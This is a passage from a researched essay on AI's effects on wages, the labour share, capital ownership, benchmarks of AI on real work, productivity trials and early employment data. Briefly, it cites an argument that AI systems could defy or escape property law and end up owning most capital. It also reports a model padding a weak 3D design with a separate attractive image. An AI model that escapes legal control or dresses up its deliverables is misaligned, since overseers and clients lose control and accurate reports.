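His main result is that the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside machines. This happens because the number of people is roughly fixed. If only people did some kind of bottleneck work, the rest of the economy would soon outgrow it, and it would become profitable to use computers there too. People therefore don't keep any bottleneck work to themselves, even though the principle of comparative advantage seems to imply that a less productive partner should still specialise in something.

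If all work is bottleneck work, output approaches

Y = A (Q + C)

Q is the economy's total computing power, C is the computing power needed to replicate everything people do at work, and A is now the output from one unit of computing. The model treats people as a certain number of extra computers. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replicate her work. If computers could do an hour of her work for $15, no competitive firm would pay her $25 for long. Workers in supplementary jobs that nobody automates earn less than it would cost computers to do their work, since otherwise firms would automate those jobs too.

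The labour share is C / (Q + C), where Q is the computing power of machines and C is the computing power equivalent to human labour. As Q grows and C stays fixed, the share falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that computing power could eventually reach 10^54 operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18. Eight billion brains would then account for less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the total.

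But this result applies to the very long run. Restrepo puts current computing power at 10^21, based on a 2023 estimate. Eight billion brains would have about 80,000 times as much, even at the low estimate for a brain. The labour share could fall much sooner if computers need far less computation than a brain to do the same job.

Restrepo also proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. If some of them could produce more by working the old way in a zone without AGI than they earned outside it, then in an efficient economy they would already be working there.

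Workers do much worse in Korinek and Suh's model, where the starting values imply that the wage after full automation is about a third of the initial wage. The results differ because Restrepo's workers begin without machines, so they can take everything they need into the zone. Korinek and Suh's workers begin with a stock of capital, and anyone who left would have to rent machines at the higher price that the automated economy pays. Restrepo acknowledges that his proof fails if people need other scarce resources. Real workers are more like Korinek and Suh's, since nearly all of them use machines, buildings or land that somebody else owns.

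The path to AGI also affects wages. If computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects firms to automate gradually, which gives workers time to move to other work. If computing power is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough can suddenly cut some people's wages, while people whose work AI still can't do earn a temporary premium.

### The same wage but a smaller share

A small example shows how people could lose their share of the economy without becoming poor. Suppose that output is

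Y = K^0.4 (H + M)^0.6

where K is capital, H is human work and M is machine work. Adding H and M together assumes that an hour of machine work is as good as an hour of human work. The exponent 0.6 means that work of both kinds earns 60% of income in a competitive market.

At first, capital (K) and human work (H) are both 100 and machine work (M) is 0, so output is 100 and people earn 60. Then machine work rises to 900 and capital rises tenfold to 1,000. Output rises tenfold to 1,000, of which human and machine work together earn 600. People now do a tenth of the work, so they still earn 60. Their wage is unchanged, but their share of output has fallen from 60% to 6%.

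This is relative disempowerment. Workers can still buy everything they could before, but the owners of machines and other capital now receive 940 of the 1,000. A general strike, which would once have stopped production, would now reduce output by only about 6%.

The wage stays the same only because capital grows along with machine work. If machine work rose to 900 while capital stayed at 100, output would rise to about 398 and the wage would fall by 60%.

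Workers fare worse if land or energy is scarce. Suppose land earns a tenth of income and nobody can make more of it, so output is K^0.3 T^0.1 (H + M)^0.6, with land T fixed at 100. The same tenfold increases in capital and total work now raise output only about eightfold. Wages fall by about a fifth and rents rise about eightfold, so renting a plot of land takes ten times as many hours of work as before. A worker who used to spend a tenth of her wage on renting land would need all of it for the same plot. She could no longer afford both a home and food, even though the country had become eight times richer, so relative disempowerment could become absolute.

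Korinek and Suh similarly find that if a fixed resource receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years, even in the slow scenario where they would otherwise rise forever.

However, this may be a distant problem. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* puts natural resources' share of world income at around 5%, with few signs of a rise. It notes that the price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. But a small average share does not protect a family that has to rent in an expensive city.

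### Why some models predict small or slow effects

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, used the task model to reach a much less dramatic conclusion. He applied Hulten's theorem, by which the gain in total productivity is roughly the fraction of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. In Fortune's *MIT economist markets overestimated AI driven productivity gains* (2024), he estimated that AI could meaningfully affect about 4.6% of tasks in the US economy within ten years, with gains of about 14%. That would make total productivity only 0.66% higher after a decade. He estimated that gross domestic product (GDP) would rise by 1.1% to 1.6%, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*. He still expected AI to widen the gap between capital and labour income.

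Acemoglu made this estimate in 2024, when he could dismiss large language models as gimmicks that write Shakespearean sonnets. Models can now finish some tasks that take a person a week. He also left out gains from better science because they might take more than ten years. Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) objected that if many gains came in years ten to fifteen, Acemoglu's paper would be misleading even if its wording was defensible.

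Acemoglu's estimate is small because of his inputs, not because he used Hulten's theorem, which gives larger numbers under other assumptions. In their middle scenario, Korinek and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI can affect 30% of the tasks people do, that people use it for 40% of that work, and that it cuts the cost of that work by about 36%, or 0.45 in logarithms. Multiplying these figures by labour's 60% share of income gives a productivity gain of about 3% (0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45).

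Weak links are another reason to expect slow change. In 1986 the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart because a rubber seal failed, although other parts worked well. Production can also be limited by its weakest part. If software accounts for 2% of spending and can't replace anything else, making it free and unlimited would make the economy only about 2% richer. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts the economist Charles Jones's point that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s, yet nobody has become 100 million times more productive.

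Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, applied this idea to US economic history and found that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation therefore raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for around half of past growth, according to *Past Automation and Future AI* (Markus' Academy, 2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists. Yet Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports that in a simulation based on the same history, output is only 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion in growth is perhaps detectable after 2100.

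Jones and Tonetti's results depend heavily on how fast machines take over the weak links. In their fastest scenario, all technology improves as quickly as computer chips have, and growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts at least 30% by then, arguing that automation will happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti allow.

Weak links are good for wages while people do them, and the labour share could even rise. In Korinek and Suh's terms, the economy in weak-link models stays on the rising side of the wage curve for a long time. These models explain why a fall in wages might be delayed, but they do not show that wages would hold up once machines could do the weak links too. They also do not imply that AI would be safe in the meantime. Jones (2026) warns in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that breaking one link can do great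 damage, for example by hacking the financial system.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Jones also co-wrote the most detailed of the 2026 models. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it, and Restrepo has been on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025. Readers may want to keep both ties in mind, though the equations are public and anyone can change the assumptions.

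Korinek and colleagues compare three possible paths with a US economy without AI. They attach no probabilities to them.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Average wage, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Total labour income, compared with no AI | +0.6% | +1.4% | +0.5% |
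| Total capital income, compared with no AI | +3.1% | +18.9% | +81.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

The extreme scenario resembles the worked example. Workers' total income hardly changes, and nearly all the extra output goes to owners of capital.

Outcomes for workers vary widely around this average. In the model, pay in cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, is 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, and nearly 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Pay in all other occupations is a third higher, because the economy is much richer and still needs workers such as electricians. The model stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could remove these workers' advantage.

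The damage could also appear as either lower pay or unemployment, depending on how easily employers can cut pay. If they could cut it freely in the extreme scenario, wages for cognitive work would be 42% lower than without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If pay were very rigid, wages would be slightly higher than without AI and unemployment would reach 24%. A low unemployment rate would therefore not show that AI had left these workers unharmed.

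Wages do worse if automation is mediocre. Korinek and colleagues model this case by combining the middle scenario's AI capabilities with less new work for people, more outright replacement of workers and a slow supply of capital. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income falls by an amount equal to 4.3% of GDP.

### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, people's prosperity depends on what they own. Thomas Piketty claimed that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel think he was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. Robots that need no human hands would stay useful as they multiplied, so this check on inequality would disappear.

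Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone earned the same return, income would become as unequal as wealth. The highest national income Gini on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

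Trammell and Patel expect inequality to exceed a Gini coefficient of 0.75 without redistribution. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth at all, and much of what poorer households own is housing, which contributes little to producing chips or robots. Ownership of company shares is far more concentrated, with a Gini coefficient above 0.9. The fastest-growing AI firms are often private, so most people can't invest in them. Someone who started with nothing would also have no wages to save from. Poor countries would face the same problem, because much of their growth has come from putting cheap labour to better use.

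The economist Brian Albrecht objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that capital's share of income can rise without reaching 100%. He explains that labour's share falls to zero only if people and machines are perfect substitutes or capital grows without limit. For capital to keep growing, its return must always exceed what savers demand plus the cost of wear and obsolescence. Scarce land could lower that return, and fast progress makes machines obsolete sooner, so investors need a higher one. Capital's share might therefore stop at 60% or 70%.

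Albrecht is right that a labour share of zero is an extreme case, and Restrepo reaches it only by assuming that computing power grows for ever. But the share doesn't have to reach zero for most people to lose economic weight. A fall from 60% to 30% would halve that weight. Albrecht goes too far when he says that perfect substitution would make labour worthless. In the worked example, people and machines are perfect substitutes, and the wage does not fall.

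Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, extends his earlier argument that people would not own all the AI for long. He points out that Trammell and Patel assume human property rights will last. If the law let AI systems own property, they would be the best investors and would end up with most of the capital. If it did not, they would find it hard to do business. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic, comparing reliance on such rights to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon and waving it at the sea. This is a serious objection to projections that run for centuries, although it depends on AI systems being able to defy or escape the law. It has much less force against a forecast for 2030.

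Mowshowitz is less worried about inequality itself. He would happily be a thousand times richer while others owned galaxies, as long as the political system was stable. He acknowledges a good objection, that great wealth becomes power.

### What the models leave out

None of these models predicts how much power people would have. Korinek and colleagues list political economy among the things they omit. Korinek and Suh's model has a single representative household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so the household still gets richer overall when wages collapse.

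The 6% labour share in the worked example has the same limitation, because it stays the same whoever owns the capital and machines. If a hundred people each supply one unit of human work and own equal shares of everything, each receives ten times as much income as before, but if one family owns everything, the rest have only their wages. Even then, the others might still have the vote, and they could use it to tax the family or to elect its allies.

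Trammell and Patel have to go beyond economics to discuss whether democracy would survive. They argue that people would not necessarily lose political power once their work is no longer needed, because the ability to do damage can also give them power. They compare the problem to staying fit, which people once did through work and now have to do at the gym. They may be right, but nothing in their account of capital and labour supports this argument. Economists can use an equation to show that a general strike would reduce output by 6%, for example, but not to show whether a government would give in to one.

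## Tests and trials of AI on real work

Economic models have to assume how much work AI can do. Researchers measure this in two main ways. One is to give AI a task that a person has already done and compare the results. The other is to give some workers access to AI before others and compare how much they get done. Both methods provide evidence about the first link, and the second method also gives some idea of what happens when an employer tries AI out.

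### GDPval

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), is a test meant to cover a broad range of office work. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose about five occupations in each, picking the ones with the highest total wages among those done mostly on computers. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a customer's quote as a spreadsheet. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average.

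For each comparison, another professional from the same occupation reads the request and ranks the human's work and the model's without knowing which is which. This takes more than an hour, so only 220 of the tasks were graded this way. A model's score is the percentage of comparisons that it wins or ties. Graders could sometimes guess which work came from AI, since the model Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time.

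When OpenAI published the test in October 2025, a competitor's model, Claude Opus 4.1, had the top score of 47.6%. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported a score of 84.9% for the new model.

Newer models would probably do better still. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks models against each other on the same tasks, but does not compare them with people. Claude Opus 5.5 led the ranking in late November, and GPT-5.5 was not in the top fifteen. When OpenAI published results with *GPT-6 Astra* in September, it did not include GDPval, but it reported a score of 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of multi-step work in business software, up from 18.1% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

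### The Remote Labor Index

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI on whole freelance projects. They bought past work, mostly from freelancers on the platform Upwork, and kept 240 projects. Each consists of a client's brief, the files the freelancer started with and the finished work. The average project cost $633 and took 29 hours, though half took less than 12. One brief asks for a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds, and another for an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for particular instruments.

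Three evaluators compare the AI's files with the freelancer's. A project counts as automated if most of them think that the AI's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. Evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but agreeing is easy when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to drop as AI's work becomes more complex.

At launch, the best system, Manus, automated 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly small jobs, accounting for $1,720 of the projects' $143,991 total cost, or 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in almost half of the AI submissions and missing parts in more than a third. Some videos lasted eight seconds when the client had asked for eight minutes. AI did better at logos, sound effects and written reports.

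Claude Fable 5 raised the top score to 15.8% in July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Center had first published a score of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that the score would have been 14.6% even if the model had failed all the remaining projects.

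The models themselves improved less than their scores did, because part of the rise came from giving them more time and better tools. In the first tests, models had one hour and up to $30 of computing for each project. In July they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI that criticised their drafts. The July setup is a fair test of what AI can do, since a firm could provide the same things. There is also evidence that the models did improve, as Opus 4.5 had scored only about 4% even after an earlier round of upgrades to the test.

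The first link also requires AI to be cheaper than people. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 a project, and about one in six of its results was acceptable. If it spent the full budget every time, a client would pay about $950 for each acceptable result, compared with an average of $633 for a freelancer. The real cost may be lower, but the client would also have to pay someone to check which results were acceptable.

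### Why the same model scored 85% and 6%

GPT-5.5 matched or beat professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, yet it completed only 6.3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham, writing for Epoch AI before GPT-5.5 came out, compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor:

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Mostly research and writing | Banking, consulting and corporate law | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models |
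| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Files the model receives | Only those it needs | Many irrelevant ones too | Only those it needs |
| Judge | Professionals | AI with a checklist | Trained human evaluators |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

Differences in task length don't explain these results. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks, yet models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no less likely to complete freelance projects that took people longer. METR, by contrast, assumes in its measurements that longer tasks are harder for AI, which works well for software. Among freelance projects, current models finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but fail to transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

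The kind of work probably matters more. A model can check a report by rereading it, but to check a ring design it has to open the file in design software, turn the ring around and notice that the prongs look wrong. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied a crude 3D model along with an attractive picture it had made separately with an image generator. An AI judge that the Center built to replace its human evaluators passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, almost three times as many as the humans did. A firm that used AI to check AI's work could likewise overestimate how much it had automated.

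This weakness may have shrunk since July. GPT-6 Astra scored 95.9% on BenchCAD, a computer-aided design test, up from 83.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The published Remote Labor Index results may therefore understate what the best models can now do.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also have different standards. A GDPval grader can prefer a flawed AI document to a professional's document with worse flaws. In the Remote Labor Index, one missing file can make a whole project unacceptable, even if the rest is excellent.

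Both tests give the model complete instructions and don't let it talk to a client or colleague, so they leave out the work of finding out what to do. Models performed worse when Patwardhan and colleagues gave them less context. The tests also exclude physical work, and the Remote Labor Index covers only 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. So neither 85% nor 16% is the fraction of all tasks that machines can do, which Korinek and Suh's wage model requires.

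Another way to estimate that fraction is to test many more tasks. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers evaluate AI's performance on over 6,000 text-based tasks, collecting more than 60,000 evaluations. They found that AI is improving gradually at many tasks at once, rather than suddenly mastering a few. This suggests most workers would see signs of AI improving at their tasks before it could do them well. Wages could still fall suddenly, as they do in Korinek and Suh's model.

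### Trials in which workers use AI

Most trials give AI to workers as an assistant. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company. An AI assistant suggested replies that agents could use or ignore during chats. The company gave it to agents at different times, so the economists could compare those who had it with those still waiting. This comparison is weaker than one based on random assignment, because managers might have chosen who went first.

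Customer-support agents using the AI assistant resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. The least skilled agents resolved about 30% more. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly. New agents also learned faster, and after two months with the assistant they did as well as agents who had worked for more than six months without it. The assistant was trained on past conversations to identify which replies worked well, so it could pass on some of the best agents' methods. That helps beginners, but it could also make experienced agents easier to replace.

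Software developers have taken part in stricter trials. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2024) combined three experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers chosen at random to get an AI coding assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a wide margin of error, and less experienced developers gained more.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial in which experienced developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The 16 developers had worked on their software projects for an average of about five years. They listed 246 tasks, and the researchers decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. The developers had expected AI to save 24% of their time,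 and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

These results are compatible. The experts already knew their projects very well, so they had less to learn from AI, and they spent time checking and correcting what it wrote. The measures also differed, since Cui and colleagues counted completed tasks and METR timed each task. METR studied only 16 developers, too few to conclude much about programmers in general, but its result is strong evidence that people can be wrong about whether AI is helping them.

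METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Ten developers from the first study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but the margin of error for each group included zero. Between 30% and 50% of the developers also said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. These may have been the tasks on which AI helped most, so the trial probably underestimated its benefit. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more than it had a year before, but could not tell by how much.

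### Trials with AI agents

An AI agent carries out a series of steps itself, so a trial can test what happens when it takes over part of a job. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters then reviewed every interview and decided whom to hire.

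AI interviews led to 12% more job offers than interviews by people, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after a month. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. When applicants could choose their interviewer, 78% chose the AI. The AI did a central part of the recruiters' job at least as well as they did, though it didn't do the whole job. The trial measured what happened to applicants, not whether the firm later needed fewer recruiters.

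*AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (Sarkar, 2025) studied companies that used the coding platform Cursor. After Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code, their developers added 39% more changes to their software. The study compared these companies with others before and after the switch, without random assignment. More experienced developers accepted the agent's code more often, perhaps because they were better at telling it what to do. If so, agents may help experts more, whereas the customer-support assistant helped beginners more.

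All of these trials used models that are now at least a year old, so they are better evidence of how people work with AI than of how much late-2026 models would help.

### When thinking gets faster but testing doesn't

*AI in Science* (2026), by Codreanu and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Nearly half used AI every day, and on average they said it saved them almost seven hours a week. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that when AI makes the early stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

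A laboratory might use AI to think of twenty experiments a month instead of ten but still have room to run only five. It would save time but make no more discoveries, unless AI also helped it choose better experiments.

The estimate of seven hours saved is less certain than the change in the backlog. The scientists estimated their own savings, as METR's developers did when they thought AI had made them faster, and there was no comparison group without AI. Google also sells AI to researchers, so it has a reason to exaggerate the time saved, but little reason to exaggerate a growing backlog of untested ideas.

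### Robots and driverless cars

Physical work is harder to judge from tests, because one robot's success in one place may not carry over to another. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) reports that a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The company called this a proof of concept. If the rate applies to each part, a robot that handles 1,000 parts in a shift would leave about 40 for a person to sort out. General-purpose language models do less well. Artificial Analysis tested several with a simulated robot for *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

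Driverless cars have a much longer record on real streets. Waymo analysed more than 270 million miles of driving up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). The cars give more than half a million rides a week. But California barred them from freeways on November 11, after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused its freeway rides nationwide. Driverless cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still fail in unusual situations that most people would handle easily.

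Progress in robotaxis matters to people who lose other work, because they often turn to driving. Uber has warned that robotaxis could mean less work for many drivers in the long run, including those who use platform work as a safety net, according to The Irish Times' *The gig economy faces its AI apocalypse* (2026).

### From doing a task to replacing a worker

Suppose a company has 100 support agents and an AI assistant lets each of them handle 15% more problems. The company could handle the same number of problems with 87 agents and dismiss the other 13. It could also keep everyone and answer customers sooner, or find that customers ask for more help when the wait is shorter. The trial would have the same result in each case. Wages might rise if agents share in the gain, or fall if the company pays less for work that now takes less skill.

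A firm might not adopt the AI at all. Chicago Booth Review lists questions that determine how a machine's ability affects a worker's job, including whether a task such as reading scans can be separated from the rest of the work and what keeps a person involved. Brand and Burnham expect that even if AI scored perfectly on tests like GDPval, the main effect would be that professionals delegate work to AI and check the results.

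New work can also appear. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that freelance projects related to AI had larger budgets and involved more hours. Both companies benefit from the idea that AI creates work, and the result doesn't show whether the freelancers who lost projects got the new ones.

Low test scores don't guarantee that jobs are safe, either. The Remote Labor Index counts a project as a failure if the AI's work is worse than the professional's, but a customer may be happy with a worse logo that costs $5 instead of $200. An employer can also reorganise the work so that AI does only the parts it is good at, and pay someone less to do the rest.

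## Employment and wage records since 2022

If employers are already replacing people with AI on a large scale, payroll records should show it. Economists have mainly studied whether occupations in which AI could do more of the work have fared worse since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Their findings are evidence about the second link, in which firms replace people, and to a lesser extent about the third, in which people lose income and bargaining power.

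### How economists measure exposure

Most exposure scores start with O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of about 830 occupations with an average of 20 to 30 tasks each. The next step is to judge how much AI could help with each task, which GPT-4 did for one common set of scores. A task scores 1 if a chatbot could at least halve the time a person needs for it, 0.5 if doing so would also require extra software built around the chatbot, and 0 otherwise. An occupation with ten equally important tasks, four scoring 1 and two scoring 0.5, therefore has an exposure of 0.5.

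Other scores are based on records of how people use AI. The Anthropic Economic Index counts how often Claude users ask for help with each O*NET task. It separates automating uses, such as telling Claude to write a report, from augmenting ones, such as asking it to comment on a draft. These records cover only one company's users and don't show whether employers then needed fewer staff.

Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared five measures and found that their scores tend to differ more for occupations with higher average scores. AI clearly can't do much of a janitor's work, but it is harder to judge how much of a paralegal's work it could do.

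### How the comparison works

Economists usually combine these scores with a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose that employment of bookkeepers falls from 100 to 97 after ChatGPT's release, while employment of electricians rises from 100 to 105. The method assumes that bookkeeper employment would also have risen to 105 without AI, so the estimated effect on bookkeepers is −8.

The estimate is right only if both occupations would have grown equally fast without ChatGPT. Nobody can observe that, but economists can check whether the two grew at the same rate in earlier years. If bookkeeping was already growing more slowly in 2019, something other than ChatGPT was slowing it then and may still be.

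Even a sound estimate measures only the change in an occupation's employment relative to a comparison group. If some bookkeepers retrained as electricians, the estimate would count them twice, once as a loss for bookkeeping and once as a gain for the comparison group. If AI reduced employment equally in both occupations, the estimate would be zero. So this method can show that AI has changed how employment is divided among occupations, but not how many jobs AI has removed from the whole economy.

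### The "Canaries" study

The best-known results come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first published in August 2025 and revised a year later. They use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Their main sample covers firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

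The sample showed no economy-wide displacement. Total employment in it rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, employment rose by about 4%.

The youngest workers did worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the rest. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report this as a 19% gap, because employment in the exposed occupations is 19% lower than it would be if it had grown at the same rate as in the others.

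The 19% figure compares employment in more exposed occupations with employment in less exposed ones, so it doesn't show how much exposed employment fell. If both groups started at 100, the gap would be 19% if less exposed employment rose to 105 and exposed employment fell to about 85, or if less exposed employment rose to about 123 and exposed employment stayed at 100. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the loss.

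Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths grew by about 10%.

The gap for young workers widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The first version of the paper reported 13%, but that figure isn't comparable with the 19% because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for what was happening at each firm.

The gap opened mostly because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs since 2022. If four of a firm's twenty junior analysts leave or are promoted in a year and the firm hires only two replacements, it will end the year with eighteen without laying anyone off. Two people who would have started their careers there will have to look elsewhere.

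The decline is also steepest where people use AI to automate tasks. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues examined automating use, augmenting use and total use together, only automating use was clearly associated with lower employment among the youngest workers. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, employment growth in that age group was about 10 percentage points lower. Augmenting use was associated with slightly higher employment among workers over 40.

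This pattern is some of the best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously hit automated work hardest. One possible explanation is that AI is good at codified knowledge, which people learn from textbooks, and worse at tacit knowledge, which they pick up on the job. A new accountant knows the rules, while an experienced one also knows which client tends to hide expenses. However, the link between codified knowledge and weak youth employment is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for education.

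### Did AI cause the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused. The hardest problem is separating the effect of AI from that of education, because exposed occupations employ many graduates and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% of workers with a degree. In a longer-running sample of firms, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates reduces the gap to 9 points, which is only weakly significant.

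Which number is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If the reason is separate from AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller number is better. But if AI is good at exactly what people learn at university, adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. It isn't possible to tell from the data which explanation is right, so a range of 9 to 18 points is a better summary than either number alone.

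Earlier trends also make the decline harder to interpret. During the pandemic, young workers in the most exposed occupations pulled ahead of those in the least exposed by about 13 points, then lost this lead by November 2022. A return to normal would have ended there, but the decline continued for another 17 points. However, job advertisements in the most exposed occupations had peaked in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT. Employment responds to a hiring slowdown with a delay, so part of the early decline probably had nothing to do with AI. This delay is a weaker explanation for why the gap was still widening in 2026.

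The US central bank started raising interest rates in March 2022, and higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring. Accounting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changes the result. However, the sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software companies. Still, leaving out technology firms or computer occupations does not eliminate the gap.

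Another reason for caution is that the ADP payroll sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the whole country. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey, it was only 2 points, which was within the margin of error.

The two sources agree closely about professional services, information and finance, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree about education, health care and public administration, where the government survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of this. The sources are fairly strong evidence that young people are finding less work in exposed office jobs in the first three industries, but not that the gap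 is 19% nationwide.

*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, also acknowledges that better data processing made some results less stable. Estimates that account for changes in each firm's overall hiring still point the same way but now depend more on technical choices.

### Government records of young workers

*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau paper, avoids relying on one payroll company by using government records that link employers to their employees. The records don't include occupations, so Tucker compared industries within each state. The paper reports that employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the fifth of industries most exposed to AI over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Up to a quarter of the relative decline may be due to interest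 rates.

The drop in hiring began immediately after ChatGPT's release, which casts doubt on AI as the cause because few firms could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within weeks. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) notes that some of these trends may predate ChatGPT once the data are adjusted. It also cites a study by Johnston and Makridis that found higher employment in more exposed sectors up to 2024.

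Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, gave each college major an exposure score based on the occupations its graduates used to enter. If half the graduates of a major became programmers and half became teachers, its score would be the average of those two occupations' scores. The score reflects past jobs, so it doesn't change if AI later keeps graduates out of programming.

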